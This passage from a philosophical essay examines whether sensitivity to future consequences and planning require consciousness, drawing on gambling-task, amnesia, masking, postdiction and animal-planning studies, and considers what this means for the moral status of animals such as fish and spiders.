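Gerrans and Sander answer that she must at least recognise the face implicitly before it can produce the feeling. This is true, and it shows that her preference isn't just a reaction to the shapes in the photograph. But recognising a friend means representing who he is, not what a future dinner with him would be like.

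They also suggest removing the photographs and asking people to imagine dining with X, Y or Z. They argue that a conditioned response needs its stimulus, and nobody was conditioned to the words. But a name can call the person to mind, and that thought can bring back the stored liking. The choice would then not depend on anything the chooser could see, yet it would still involve no simulation of the dinner.

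An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing what the dinner would be like without changing the patient's past experience with her friends. Suppose she has always enjoyed one friend's conversation and another friend's cooking, and she likes the first friend slightly more. She then learns that the dinner will be in a room too noisy for talking, and that the guests will cook. She should now pick the second friend's photograph if she implicitly anticipates the evening, but still pick the first if she relies on a stored liking. Picking the second would show that something about the future had influenced her choice, but not that she simulated the evening at that moment, because she might have a stored prediction of what each friend brings to a dinner. No one has reported such a test, and Gerrans and Sander's patient is hypothetical, so even her original preferences are a guess.

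Gerrans and Sander also claim support from the gambling task, citing a study by Ian Tomb and colleagues in which only the best players showed the predicted bodily responses, while moderately good players improved without them. They argue that if explicit knowledge did not produce this improvement, implicit information must have. But Maia and McClelland's results make explicit knowledge a likely cause. Even if the information was implicit, information about how a deck has paid does not yet represent what it will pay.

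The patient may also be more aware than the example suggests. Gerrans and Sander say that the emotional information reaches awareness as a feeling. If so, she would know that she prefers one photograph but be unable to say where the preference came from. Many ordinary likes and dislikes are probably like this.

### Choosing for a future that one cannot imagine

People with severe episodic amnesia cannot recall particular events from their lives, and many also cannot imagine particular events in their future. If people had to imagine enjoying a later reward in order to value it, those who cannot do so would place little value on delayed rewards.

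In 2012, Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues tested this with a man known as K.C., who had lost both abilities after a motorcycle accident. They asked him to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where V is the present value of an amount A after a delay D, and k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. For someone with a k of 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 today. K.C.'s choices were systematic, and both his rate of discounting and his consistency were within the range of people without amnesia. Yet he could not imagine what he would do with the money, or explain why he sometimes preferred to wait. The same group later reported ordinary discounting in other people with amnesia.

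These results are strong evidence that people can take delayed consequences into account without episodic foresight, but not that they can do so without awareness. K.C. had access awareness of both consequences, since he could read the two sums and the delay, understood what they meant, and could say which he had chosen. He chose without imagining a scene in which he received the money, and people without amnesia may not need to imagine one either. Someone can prefer $100 next month to $40 today because the first sum is much larger and a month isn't long.

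Experiments with amnesic patients on the gambling task come closer to showing an effect of consequences that people cannot report. A patient who forgets each card soon after taking it cannot cite a deck's past results as a reason to avoid it. Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues found that such patients did not learn to choose well, but their version put a long delay between each choice and its result. According to Fernie and Tunney, amnesic patients can learn the task without such delays. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that emotional learning can survive profound amnesia in at least some patients.

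In these cases, past losses affect a patient's choices after she has lost any conscious memory of them. Newell and Shanks warn against treating such past causes as unconscious influences if the person is aware of the current belief that they led to. For example, you may have forgotten that your mother once told you spinach is healthy, but if you order it because you think it is good for you, you know your reason. The patient may likewise know that she dislikes deck B. To find out, researchers would need to ask her to rate the decks at the moment of choice.

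### Symbols too brief to see

Experimenters have also tried to keep people from seeing the cue that predicts an action's outcome. In a 2008 study, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues briefly flashed abstract symbols and masked them with other patterns. After each symbol, the participant could play safe or take a risk that would win or lose money, depending on the symbol. In a separate test, participants could not reliably tell the masked symbols apart. Over many trials, they still came to take the risk more often after winning symbols than after losing ones. Brain scans showed activity in the striatum that fitted a model of learning from prediction errors.

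If participants were unaware of the symbols, the consequences of taking the risk affected their choices through information they could not report. They were aware of almost everything else, including the money, the two options and the result of each gamble. A stored value for taking the risk after each symbol would be enough to produce the behaviour, without any representation of the coming win or loss.

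The finding has not held up well. Lina Skora and colleagues repeated the study using a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. When they followed the original methods, participants again seemed to learn without awareness, but a separate check could not establish that the whole group had been unaware. They then ran an improved version in which they adjusted the symbols to each person's threshold of visibility, asked about awareness on every trial and left out trials on which people had seen something. This time they found evidence that participants had not learned. Earlier experiments by the same group had also failed to find such learning without awareness.

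Leaving out "aware" trials after the fact tends to produce false evidence of unconscious learning, because a few glimpsed symbols remain in the data. This bias makes the absence of learning more convincing. However, the symbols that are hardest to see also give the brain the least to learn from, so participants may have failed to learn because the signal was too weak for any learning, conscious or not. The newer experiments give good reason to distrust the original result, but they can't show that people need awareness itself to learn.

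### How far scepticism should go

Newell and Shanks reviewed research on the gambling task and several other areas, and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They think researchers have measured awareness poorly, overlooked simpler explanations of famous results and too readily accepted conclusions that match their intuitions. Studies of the gambling task support much of this complaint, since more precise questions revealed knowledge that participants had but the original questions had missed.

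Phillips makes a related case about perception, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in unconscious processes. He describes an experiment by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau in which people judged the tilt of a faint pattern in each of two intervals, only one of which contained a pattern. They then bet on one of their two answers. As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance, so there was no sign of perception without awareness. Phillips questions whether the bets measured confidence, because people may just have bet on the interval in which they had noticed a pattern. But he thinks the result fits a large body of evidence in which a single conscious signal explains both what people can do and what they report. He argues that a theory with one signal should be the default because it is simpler than one with two.

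Simplicity is a weaker guide for explaining learned preferences. Even if a gambler's conscious knowledge explains her choices, we must still explain how she acquired it, and presumably much of that learning was never conscious. The default that Phillips defends concerns what people perceive, not whether they are aware of why they like one deck more than another.

Some psychologists and philosophers accept the criticism of existing methods but reject the general conclusion. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that research has not established an intelligent unconscious that makes sophisticated decisions, but worry that readers will infer that there are no unconscious influences on decisions at all. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, likewise welcome stricter methods but consider scepticism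 about unconscious processes unwarranted. This position seems more reasonable, because if an experiment measured awareness poorly, we don't know whether its participants were aware and can't conclude that they were.

Newell and Shanks recommend that researchers use other tasks, ones that draw people's attention away from what the experimenter is studying. In the gambling task, by contrast, players have nothing to do but think about four decks of cards, and in many versions an experimenter interrupts them every few minutes to ask what they have worked out. Turnbull and colleagues report that players learn in much the same way in a version about 25 times faster, which leaves them little time to reflect. Speed alone doesn't show that players are unaware of which decks are good, because they can consult a gut feeling instantly. But if people sometimes act on consequences that they cannot report,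 they are more likely to do so when they are busy with something else.

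## Whether planning requires consciousness

A gambler who avoids a bad deck without being able to say why may be relying on a feeling about the deck, which takes no planning. Several theorists think planning is more closely connected with consciousness, but they may mean that consciousness helps animals plan, that no animal can plan without it, or that planning shows an animal to be conscious. These claims are easy to confuse, and Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, criticize research on what consciousness does for false assumptions and a lack of clarity. If consciousness helps some animals plan but others can plan without it, planning may be only weak evidence of consciousness, whereas if planning requires consciousness, every animal that plans must be conscious.

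### Why conscious vision may be slow

In *Looking ahead*, Fleming and Michel defend a theory that connects planning with conscious vision. The theory starts from evidence that people become conscious of what they see surprisingly late. *Looking ahead* is a reply to 34 commentaries on the theory and was published with them in June 2026.

In one experiment, viewers watch a stream of images, each made of two short vertical bars, one above the other. The bars are slightly misaligned in the first image and usually aligned in the rest. Viewers see the misalignment throughout the stream and correctly report its direction about 75% of the time. But if an image with the opposite misalignment appears up to 450 milliseconds after the first, their accuracy falls to chance. Psychologists call such effects postdictive, because a later event changes how an earlier one looks. Others span somewhat shorter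 intervals. For example, two aligned line segments look misaligned if a rectangle appears between them up to 200 milliseconds later.

Fleming and Michel infer that viewers were not yet conscious of the first image when the later one arrived, because otherwise the later image would have come too late to change anything. They conclude that conscious vision usually takes at least 350 milliseconds, though they allow that the delay varies. People can react much faster, for example by starting to move their eyes towards a picture of an animal within 150 milliseconds. If the 350-millisecond estimate is right, unconscious vision must trigger these reactions, and conscious vision must be for something slower.

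Critics reply that conscious vision could be fast but provisional. A viewer might see the first misalignment almost at once, then lose it when her brain revises the scene. Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin found some support for this in experiments where they briefly showed people a shape followed by a mask that normally hides it. People detected the shape better when they had to answer quickly, so the information seems to have been available for a moment before it disappeared.

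Fleming and Michel consider such replies ad hoc. Almost everyone accepts that a mask arriving 70 milliseconds after a shape can make it invisible, and the evidence for the longer effects is of the same type. Viewers know what to look for and have nothing else to do, yet they cannot identify the target. They also cite an experiment in which a dot appeared on the left and then, a tenth of a second later, on the right, so that it seemed to move across. Some people had to respond when it passed the middle, others when it reached the right. If people first saw the dot on the right and only afterwards filled in the movement, they should have responded sooner to its arrival than to its passing the middle. The response times were the same. But the brain might register that something moved as soon as it registers the new position, and fill in the details later. The delay in this experiment was also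 far shorter than 450 milliseconds.

The postdictive effects show that what people report can depend on events nearly half a second apart, but they don't show that there is an initial period when people are conscious of nothing. If early, provisional seeing is conscious, it could also guide the fast reactions that the theory assigns to unconscious vision.

### From slow vision to planning

Even if conscious vision is slow, it needn't serve planning, because animals do many other things slowly. Browning and Veit (2026), in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, mention moving between feeding grounds, finding shelter and dealing with other members of the species. A deer that takes ten seconds to leave a meadow could be acting on a cached value instead of planning. The timing evidence may rule out a role for conscious vision in dodging a thrown apple, but it doesn't show that conscious vision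 serves planning rather than some other slow activity.

Fleming and Michel have separate evidence for that step. In some experiments, people see a word such as "referee" and then have to complete "ref" to make any other word. They do this easily when they have seen the word clearly. When it appears too briefly for them to report it, they write "referee" more often than expected by chance. The patient GY, who reports no visual experience in part of his field of view because of brain damage, had a similar problem. Researchers asked him to say "down" when a pattern appeared in the upper part of the field and "up" when it appeared in the lower part. In his blind area he tended to name the actual location, and he made this mistake more often when the pattern had higher contrast.

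A stronger signal should have helped GY, so his result suggests that people need awareness of a stimulus to override their automatic response to it. But neither task requires people to generate and compare future states. Planning sometimes requires overriding a habit, so this evidence makes it plausible that consciousness helps planning, but it doesn't show that people cannot plan without consciousness.

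The remaining support comes from evolution. In clear ocean water, a beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength within 24 metres, and in coastal or fresh water within 2 to 7 metres. In air, the distance is over 25 kilometres. A fish that first sees a predator one metre away, approaching at 5 metres per second, has a fifth of a second to react. A land animal that first sees a predator 100 metres away, approaching at the same speed, has 20 seconds. In a simulation by Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver, prey that planned their escape survived more often than prey that followed habits, and the advantage was greatest with a moderate amount of cover. Fleming and Michel therefore think visual consciousness evolved after vertebrates moved onto land, about 400 million years ago.

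The simulation gives good reason to think that planning became more useful on land. It doesn't bear directly on consciousness, since the simulated prey planned but presumably had no experiences.

### Keeping imagination apart from perception

Fleming and Michel connect planning to consciousness through the need to distinguish imagined events from perceived ones. If you stand by a fence and imagine an aggressive dog jumping over it, you should conclude that this is a bad place to stand, but you shouldn't see a dog and run. If the brain simulates events with the same machinery it uses for perception, it needs some way to distinguish which signals reflect the world as it is now. They call this reality monitoring, and suggest that conscious experience consists of the signals that the monitor selects as reliable. The same monitor could signal when an animal has looked for long enough and can start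 to plan.

On this theory, an animal is conscious of the scene in which it plans, but most of the planning is unconscious, so the theory is not about explicit planning. Bursts of hippocampal activity can run through a possible route in less than 200 milliseconds. If people experienced each burst, the simulated scenes would compete with what they were seeing.

In *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn object that unconscious model-based planning probably doesn't exist. If they are right, perceptual consciousness must be for conscious planning or for something other than planning, and they argue for the latter.

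Those who doubt that planning can be unconscious have a point about the evidence. Recordings from rats have not shown that theta sweeps represent the available options, contribute to an evaluation and affect the choice. In the study by Wittkuhn and colleagues, the people who learned hidden sequences without noticing them seem to have updated a predictive map, which doesn't require planning. But it is much harder to show that unconscious planning doesn't exist than that nobody has demonstrated it. And even if all known planning were conscious, it might not depend on consciousness.

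Conscious planning raises another problem for the theory. If people experience whatever the monitor classifies as real, a person who deliberately pictures a sofa in her living room should take it for a real sofa. Fleming and Michel accept something close to this. They think a vivid image does pass the monitor and seems real at first, until other knowledge corrects the impression. There is evidence that people confuse faint images with imagined ones. But this treats deliberate imagination as a partial failure of monitoring, although people find it useful for deciding whether a sofa will fit. They answer that the image may not need to be conscious to be useful, since people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, do well on many tasks that seem to need them. This reply is reasonable, but it also weakens any argument that planning requires experience because we experience our own planning.

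Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, raise a more general objection. They argue that a system can carry out all the functions in the theory without consciousness, which may leave consciousness epiphenomenal, with no effects of its own. A conventional chess program, for example, solves the problem of the imagined dog by storing the actual position separately from the positions it is evaluating, so it never treats one as the other.

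A defender can answer that the theory concerns animals, whose brains use the same areas to perceive and to imagine. Consciousness could still have a function in animals even if other systems can plan without it, just as the heart is useful even though a machine can pump blood. But a defender who says this gives up the general claim that planning requires consciousness. The answer also doesn't explain why selecting reliable signals should feel like anything.

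Fleming and Michel support that connection by pointing to how much monitoring would explain. It would account for why people have one coherent experience although their brains represent many things at once, and why an illusion still looks real to someone who knows about it. Patients with blindsight, like GY, never insist that the world is as their unconscious vision represents it. All this fits the view that a monitor controls what reaches access awareness. Phenomenal consciousness may accompany access awareness, but that claim needs a separate argument.

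In their reply, Fleming and Michel discuss how far their conclusions extend to other senses and to aquatic animals, and maintain that the distance at which an animal can see strongly constrains theories of consciousness. They can also point to two testable predictions. Animals that see only a short distance should not show the longest postdictive effects, and hippocampal replay during planning should begin only once an animal is confident about what it sees. If both predictions were confirmed, it would be hard to dismiss the link between slow vision and planning as speculation about evolution.

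### Consciousness as the source of the simulation

Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, propose that the function of consciousness is to generate representations detached from current input, including the results of actions the agent hasn't taken. On this view, a rat's theta sweep down a maze arm it is not in would be a natural candidate for consciousness, whereas Fleming and Michel would expect it to be unconscious.

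The argument begins with behaviour that seems to need awareness. A patient known as DF could not say which way a slot was tilted, but she could post a letter through it. She failed when the lights went out and she had to wait a few seconds. Similarly, in conditioning, if a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they notice the connection. If the tone ends before the puff, they seem to learn only if they notice. Posting the letter after a delay and learning across the gap both require the brain to represent something that is no longer present. Kanai and colleagues see planning and imagination as further examples of this ability.

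They explain the ability by analogy with variational autoencoders, which are neural networks with two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. Given new numbers, the decoder can also produce an image the network has never received. They suggest that signals from higher brain areas to lower ones act like the decoder.

If consciousness is this ability, planning requires it, because planning involves generating representations of states that haven't happened. But the evidence mostly concerns remembering something for a few seconds, which is very different from comparing possible futures. The conditioning result is also less secure than it looks. In *Consciousness doesn't do that*, a summary of a paper by Michel, Grilo (2026) reports that people who have been told about the connection still fail to learn across the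 gap if something distracts them, and that such learning can occur even under anaesthesia. A decoder network also generates images, so anyone who infers consciousness from generation alone has to accept that the network is conscious or explain what it lacks.

Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, believe that most other animals have experiences, but that conscious thought, which includes reflection and deliberation, is largely human. It mainly simulates things that are absent, such as past quarrels and hoped-for successes. When someone imagines an action and its outcome, different parts of her mind can react against it before she acts. Conscious thought therefore influences action indirectly, and in their view it evolved mostly to help people live in complex societies.

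Their best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to think in certain ways. Athletes who rehearsed a skill mentally improved nearly as much as those who practised it. People who anticipated regret decided differently, and people who couldn't reflect became more impulsive. Random assignment makes it likely that the instructions changed the behaviour. But asking a tennis player to imagine her serve changes both what her brain simulates and what she is aware of, and the simulation alone might have helped her. The results support the claim that conscious simulation helps people plan, provided the awareness itself contributes something. They give no reason to think a rat needs conscious thought to plan a route.

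### Feeling what a goal is worth

A planner that can simulate outcomes still needs to know which ones are good. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson argue that animals learn this from how the outcomes feel. Their argument builds on outcome devaluation. In one of their experiments, rats learned to press a lever for a sugar solution, then became ill from a single injection given after they drank it. When they next had access to the lever, they pressed about as much as before. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime.

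This is odd if the rats' planning could already use the aversion they had acquired. Balleine and Dickinson conclude that the illness changed how the rats' bodies would react to the sugar, but that the part of the mind that represents goals had no direct access to this change. The rats had to taste the sugar again and feel disgust before they assigned it a lower value. In a later experiment, this second taste reduced responding less in rats given an anti-nausea drug beforehand.

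The premises fit together well except for the last, that the rats consciously felt the disgust. The experiments show that a bodily reaction to the taste has to occur before the goal loses value. An unconscious signal of that reaction could lower the value just as well, and the drug would presumably weaken the signal along with any feeling. Balleine and Dickinson can reply that rats make disgusted faces much as people do, and that people learn the same lesson through a feeling they can describe. This makes it more likely that the rats feel something, but it doesn't show that the feeling lowered the goal's value.

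Even if Balleine and Dickinson's argument succeeds, it ties consciousness to learning a goal's value, not to planning how to reach the goal. A rat that felt disgust at the sugar yesterday could choose today without feeling anything. A rat that used a predictive map instead of planning would also need to know what the sugar was worth. The argument therefore supports the claim that animals with goals have feelings better than it supports the claim that planning is conscious.

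### Counterfactual inference as a mark of cognition

In *From Allostatic Agents to Counterfactual Cognisers* (2020), Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy ask where cognition begins. Many biologists would call bacteria cognitive because bacteria adjust to their surroundings. Corcoran and colleagues think this hides an important difference. Some organisms correct a disturbance once it occurs, and others prepare for one when they detect a signal that usually precedes it. By their criterion, an organism is cognitive only if it can detach itself from the present and infer what would happen if it acted in different ways.

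They state it in terms of active inference, a theory on which organisms act so as to bring about the observations they expect to have if they are to survive. To choose between policies, an organism calculates the expected free energy G of each policy π and prefers the lowest:

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\bigl[H(P(o\mid s))\bigr]$$

Here Q(o | π) is the organism's prediction of what it would observe under the policy, and P(o) describes what it prefers to observe. The first term measures how much the two differ. The second term measures how ambiguous its observations would be in the states s that the policy leads to.

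Suppose a rat's preferences give food a weight of 0.9 and no food a weight of 0.1. It predicts food with a probability of 0.9 in the left arm and 0.5 in the right, and it would see equally clearly in both. The first term is then 0 for left and 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 for right, so it goes left. To make this calculation, it has to predict what it would find on the right, even if it never goes there.

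This is close to what planning means here, and it excludes the gut bacteria that prepare for low oxygen when they warm up. But it is a criterion for cognition and does not refer to experience. A heating system that calculated the temperature at six o'clock with and without heating would make much the same kind of inference, and few people would think it was conscious. Getting from counterfactual inference to consciousness requires another premise, such as Fleming and Michel's claim about monitoring or Kanai's claim about generation.

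Kanai and colleagues describe infotaxis, in which an animal searching for the source of a smell moves where it can expect to gain the most information. They think many creatures probably search this way. If these creatures actually predict what they would learn from each move, a strong enough version of the premise that planning requires consciousness would imply that all of them are conscious.

### Spiders that take the long way round

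Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* eat other spiders and often approach them by a roundabout route. Wilcox and Jackson discuss these detours together with planning ahead in *Cognitive Abilities of Araneophagic Jumping Spiders* (1998). The NZ Herald reports that the spider sometimes loses sight of its prey on the way. Its article covers research into whether these spiders can plan as larger-brained mammals do, and whether their good vision or their habitat explains any such ability.

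*Portia* can choose between two detours when only one leads to the prey. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, investigated whether it can also tell when it needs a detour at all. The spider could see a lure, either prey or a piece of leaf, only at the start of a trial, and water limited where it could walk. The design is clever because the spider can't simply walk towards a lure it can't see, and a spider that just liked to explore the available path should do so after seeing a leaf too.

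Success on such tasks would show that the spider acts on stored information about something out of sight, but it might still not be planning when it walks. While it can see the prey, it could trace each walkway back from the prey with its eyes, remember where the one without a gap starts, and then simply head for that point. To test for search, an experimenter could let the spider discover halfway that two paths had been exchanged, as in the swapped-rooms test, and see whether it chose correctly on its next trip. A small brain alone is no reason to expect failure, since simulations suggest that thousands or tens of thousands of neurons are enough to model objects and predict what they will do.

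If the spider *Portia* does plan, Fleming and Michel's theory seems to imply that it is conscious, because it hunts by sight over a distance and has to keep the prey it remembers apart from what it currently sees. They could accept this, or they could say that the spider keeps the two apart by some simpler, unconscious means, but then a mammal might do the same. It would also be fair to deny that the spider plans, as long as the reason comes from experiments. Denying it because a spider couldn't be conscious would assume that planning requires consciousness, which is what the spider was supposed to test.

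### Fish that seem to plan

The theory implies that most fish lack conscious vision, so it can also be tested by looking for planning in fish. Fleming and Michel make exceptions for fish that live in places with plenty of cover, such as coral reefs and tide pools. Groupers on reefs show moray eels where prey is hiding, and gobies learn the layout of the shallows and can later jump from one tide pool to another. Both are good candidates for planning, but a grouper might have learned that signalling tends to bring food, and a goby might use a predictive map instead.

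In *Fish see further than you might think*, Allen argues that the objects that matter to fish lie outside the 450-millisecond window, so if reality monitoring is an important function of consciousness, it probably evolved well before vertebrates left the water. A fish that notices a predator five metres away, approaching at 5 metres per second, has a second before it arrives. Browning and Veit add that fish also hear, smell and sense vibrations and electric fields, often over greater distances than they can see. Some sharks stalk their prey slowly enough to use conscious vision, and cleaner fish recognise marks on their own bodies in a mirror. In *Conscious vision in fish*, Jablonka and Englander conclude from fish cognition and evolution that most fish probably see consciously.

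These objections seriously weaken the idea that life on land marks the boundary. They weaken the link with planning less, because a fish with a second to spare has time to plan but may not do so.

The inference that a fish without planning has no conscious vision also assumes that conscious vision requires planning, not just that planning requires consciousness. The evolutionary argument supports this assumption only if conscious vision had no other use that could have favoured it, and making the slow decisions Browning and Veit describe is an obvious alternative use. Fleming and Michel leave open whether a fish with unconscious vision might be conscious in other ways, for example by feeling pain.

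### Whether planning is evidence of consciousness

Michel has argued separately that planning, along with most other standard signs of consciousness, gives a sceptic no reason to think that an animal is conscious. This claim is compatible with his theory about why conscious vision evolved, since consciousness could contribute to planning in some animals while others plan without it.

Grilo gives two main reasons why people may wrongly conclude that a task requires consciousness. The first is that they see a conscious state accompany the task and assume that the task depends on that state being conscious. Someone remembering the angle of a line may feel that she relies on her mental image, but people with aphantasia remember the angle equally well. The second is that researchers usually keep people unaware of a stimulus by masking it or making it faint, which also makes it harder to distinguish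 from other stimuli. Difficult tasks need stronger signals, so if people failed to plan with a masked cue, they might have failed because the signal was poor, not because they were unaware of it.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), finds much of this critique convincing but disputes the claim about signal strength. One might object that strong signals are part of what makes perception conscious, so controlling for them would be like controlling for bone length in a study of height. Michel replies that signal strength and consciousness don't always go together. The blindsight patient DB was sometimes more accurate where he reported no awareness than where he reported some. This would be decisive if we could rely on his reports, but a cautious patient may deny a faint experience.

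Researchers could avoid much of the problem by making the cue equally easy to identify in both conditions, so that only awareness differs, and then asking people to use the cue to work out a new route. If only the aware group succeeded, signal strength would not explain the difference. Experiments that match performance in this way have so far produced preliminary evidence that consciousness matters for judging one's own accuracy, and GY's errors suggest that it matters for overriding automatic responses. Both abilities should help people plan, but they are distinct from planning itself.

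Planning could still be evidence of consciousness without requiring it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often conscious animals plan than unconscious ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{conscious}\mid\text{plans})}{P(\text{not conscious}\mid\text{plans})} = \frac{P(\text{plans}\mid\text{conscious})}{P(\text{plans}\mid\text{not conscious})}\times\frac{P(\text{conscious})}{P(\text{not conscious})}$$

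If planning required consciousness, one clear case of planning would prove that an animal was conscious. Suppose instead that half of all conscious species plan and a quarter of unconscious ones do. Someone who started with even odds that spiders are conscious should move to two to one in favor after learning that they plan, or to three to two against after learning that they don't.

The quarter and the half are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. To estimate them, we would need a sample of animals that we already knew to be unconscious. Studies of people can show whether awareness helps a person plan, but a spider might plan by a different mechanism, so we couldn't use even a large effect in people to estimate how often unconscious animals plan.

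## What future-sensitivity implies for moral status

Lawmakers have to decide how animal-protection laws should treat spiders and fish without knowing how often unconscious animals plan. Their decision depends on which beings have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Someone who kicks a neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour, but kicking his dog also wrongs the dog.

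Future-directed behaviour can bear on a being's moral status in two ways. It may be evidence that the being is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. Looking ahead may also matter in itself, because a being with plans for next year seems to lose more by dying today. If we already knew that jays felt pain, their planning would add nothing to the case for their sentience, but it might still make killing them worse.

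### Planning as a marker of sentience

Researchers who look for consciousness in animals often rely on markers. *Fishnition* describes these as clusters of properties associated with conscious processes, which can separate likely candidates from unlikely ones. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) profiles each species along five dimensions, including integration across time, instead of ranking all species on one scale.

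Kaufmann (2021), in *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness*, argues that flexible and spontaneous planning reveals this dimension, and that researchers have neglected observational evidence. Her main example is Santino, a male chimpanzee in a zoo who threw stones at visitors. Over more than ten years of observation, he collected stones from the moat and hid them. When he ran out of stones, he made discs from concrete. He was calm while he gathered and hid these missiles, and agitated only when he threw them. Mathias Osvath, who reported the behaviour, took this difference as a sign that Santino was preparing for a later state of mind.

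Kaufmann calls this unambiguous evidence of planning, which seems too strong. Santino had years to learn that stones hidden near the visitors' area were useful and that visitors stayed close if he kept calm. An animal with only cached values could learn much of this. Her other example is the male orangutan, whose long calls in the evening indicate the direction he will travel the next day. He must carry some information about the route overnight, but he could have stored it without comparing the route with others.

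Even a clear case of planning would be evidence of sentience only if we also assumed something about what consciousness is for. Irwin (2020), in *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness*, reports that several theorists think the essential role of consciousness is to evaluate actions and anticipate their consequences. He also accepts that adaptive behaviour, from the movements of microbes to the complex instincts of vertebrates, can occur without conscious reflection. Future-sensitivity alone is therefore a poor marker of sentience.

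Irwin also describes Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt's list of indicators of conscious feeling, which includes learning from reward and punishment, showing frustration, and taking painkillers when they are available. None of these requires an animal to plan, and cached values are enough for learning from reward and punishment. If the list is good, an animal could qualify as sentient without looking ahead, so failing a planning test would be little reason to deny that it can suffer.

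Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined 53 possible indicators of consciousness in 12 groups of invertebrates. It suggests that if people can perform a function unconsciously, that function alone may provide no evidence of consciousness in another animal, and it counts planning among such functions. But the evidence it cites concerns behaviour simpler than planning. In one study, researchers flashed an iced tea's brand name too briefly for people to notice, and thirsty participants tended to choose that brand. Rethink Priorities notes that some similar studies have failed to replicate. It also cites a sleepwalker who drove his car and attacked his mother-in-law with a tire iron. This case is harder to dismiss, though much of a familiar drive could be habit.

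The principle is also too strict. If people can plan unconsciously but rarely do, planning could still be evidence of consciousness in an animal with a similar brain. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a framework by Leonard Dung and Albert Newen that allows for this. Strong indicators are direct evidence of consciousness, while an animal must show weak ones repeatedly or to a high degree. Planning would presumably be a weak indicator.

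A more serious problem is that we often don't know whether the animal planned at all. Brea's simulated jays cached food as real jays did, though the simulated ones never looked ahead. This uncertainty weakens the evidence. Suppose again that half of conscious species plan and a quarter of unconscious ones do, and that we start with even odds that a species is conscious. If we are certain that it plans, our confidence that it is conscious should rise to 67%, and if we are certain that it doesn't, our confidence should fall to 40%. If an experiment leaves us 50% sure that it plans, our confidence should be about 53%, only slightly above the 50% we started with.

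### Theories that suit their readers

Mazor's *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* gives another reason for caution. No evidence can prove whether a fish has experiences, so a theory may succeed partly because it lets people feel better about what they already do. Fleming and Michel's theory, which ties conscious vision to planning and denies it to most fish, is reassuring for people who eat fish. Mazor cites an experiment in which people attributed less of a mind to sheep and cows when they expected to eat meat afterwards than when they expected to eat fruit. He also notes that a new wave of theories restricting consciousness to living things coincided with worries about how we would have to treat conscious AI.

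Mazor accepts that a convenient theory may still be true. Fleming and Michel's theory makes testable predictions, and they leave open whether fish feel pain. But Mazor's warning also applies to the choice of markers. If planning counts heavily, apes and jays will score well, while the fish and chickens that people eat in huge numbers may not. Researchers should therefore be able to explain why planning is a better sign of suffering than, say, an injured animal's willingness to give up food for a painkiller.

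Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, sees strong reasons to remain agnostic about which animals are conscious, because researchers can only infer consciousness. But agnosticism would not justify treating fish as unconscious, because doing so could harm them if they are conscious.

### Whether death harms a being that never looks ahead

Many people think hurting an animal is worse than killing it painlessly, but they think the opposite about an adult human. Tooley (1972) similarly argues in *Abortion and Infanticide* that it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill it. This is because, in his view, a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one.

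Tooley's argument starts from the idea that rights protect what their holders can want. In a simplified version, someone's right to something means that if she wants it, others are obligated not to take it from her. Tooley considers a machine that searches for an electrical outlet to recharge its batteries. If searching were enough for wanting, the machine could have a right to be recharged. He avoids this result by requiring the holder of a right to be a subject of experiences. A being without consciousness cannot meet this requirement, however sensitive it is to the future.

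The argument then depends on the claim that a being can want to go on living only if it has a concept of itself as lasting through time. A kitten can want its pain to stop now, but if it has no idea of its own future, it can't want that future. Having such a concept goes well beyond representing what will happen next, since an animal might represent food in the next room without having any thought about itself. Tooley concludes that human infants have no right to life either, and that adult cats and dogs may have one.

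Many readers will take the conclusion about infants as a reason to reject a premise. The premise that ties rights to what someone is able to want seems the most vulnerable. A baby can have a right to money that her grandmother left her, although she has no concept of an inheritance and can't want one. If her later interests are enough to give her that right, they might also give her a right to live.

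Other philosophers require less than a concept of self. According to *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* (2026), Peter Singer argues that preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy as many preferences as possible, should regard death as harmful to the extent that it frustrates preferences about the future. Martha Nussbaum holds that death harms a being by interrupting projects that extend over time and making the being's effort futile. She thinks mammals and birds have such projects but fish probably don't.

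Singer's argument applies only to animals that represent something in the future and want it. A predictive map could meet this condition, since the animal may want one of the outcomes in it, but a cached value doesn't, because it represents no outcome that death could prevent. So an animal might have preferences about the future without planning.

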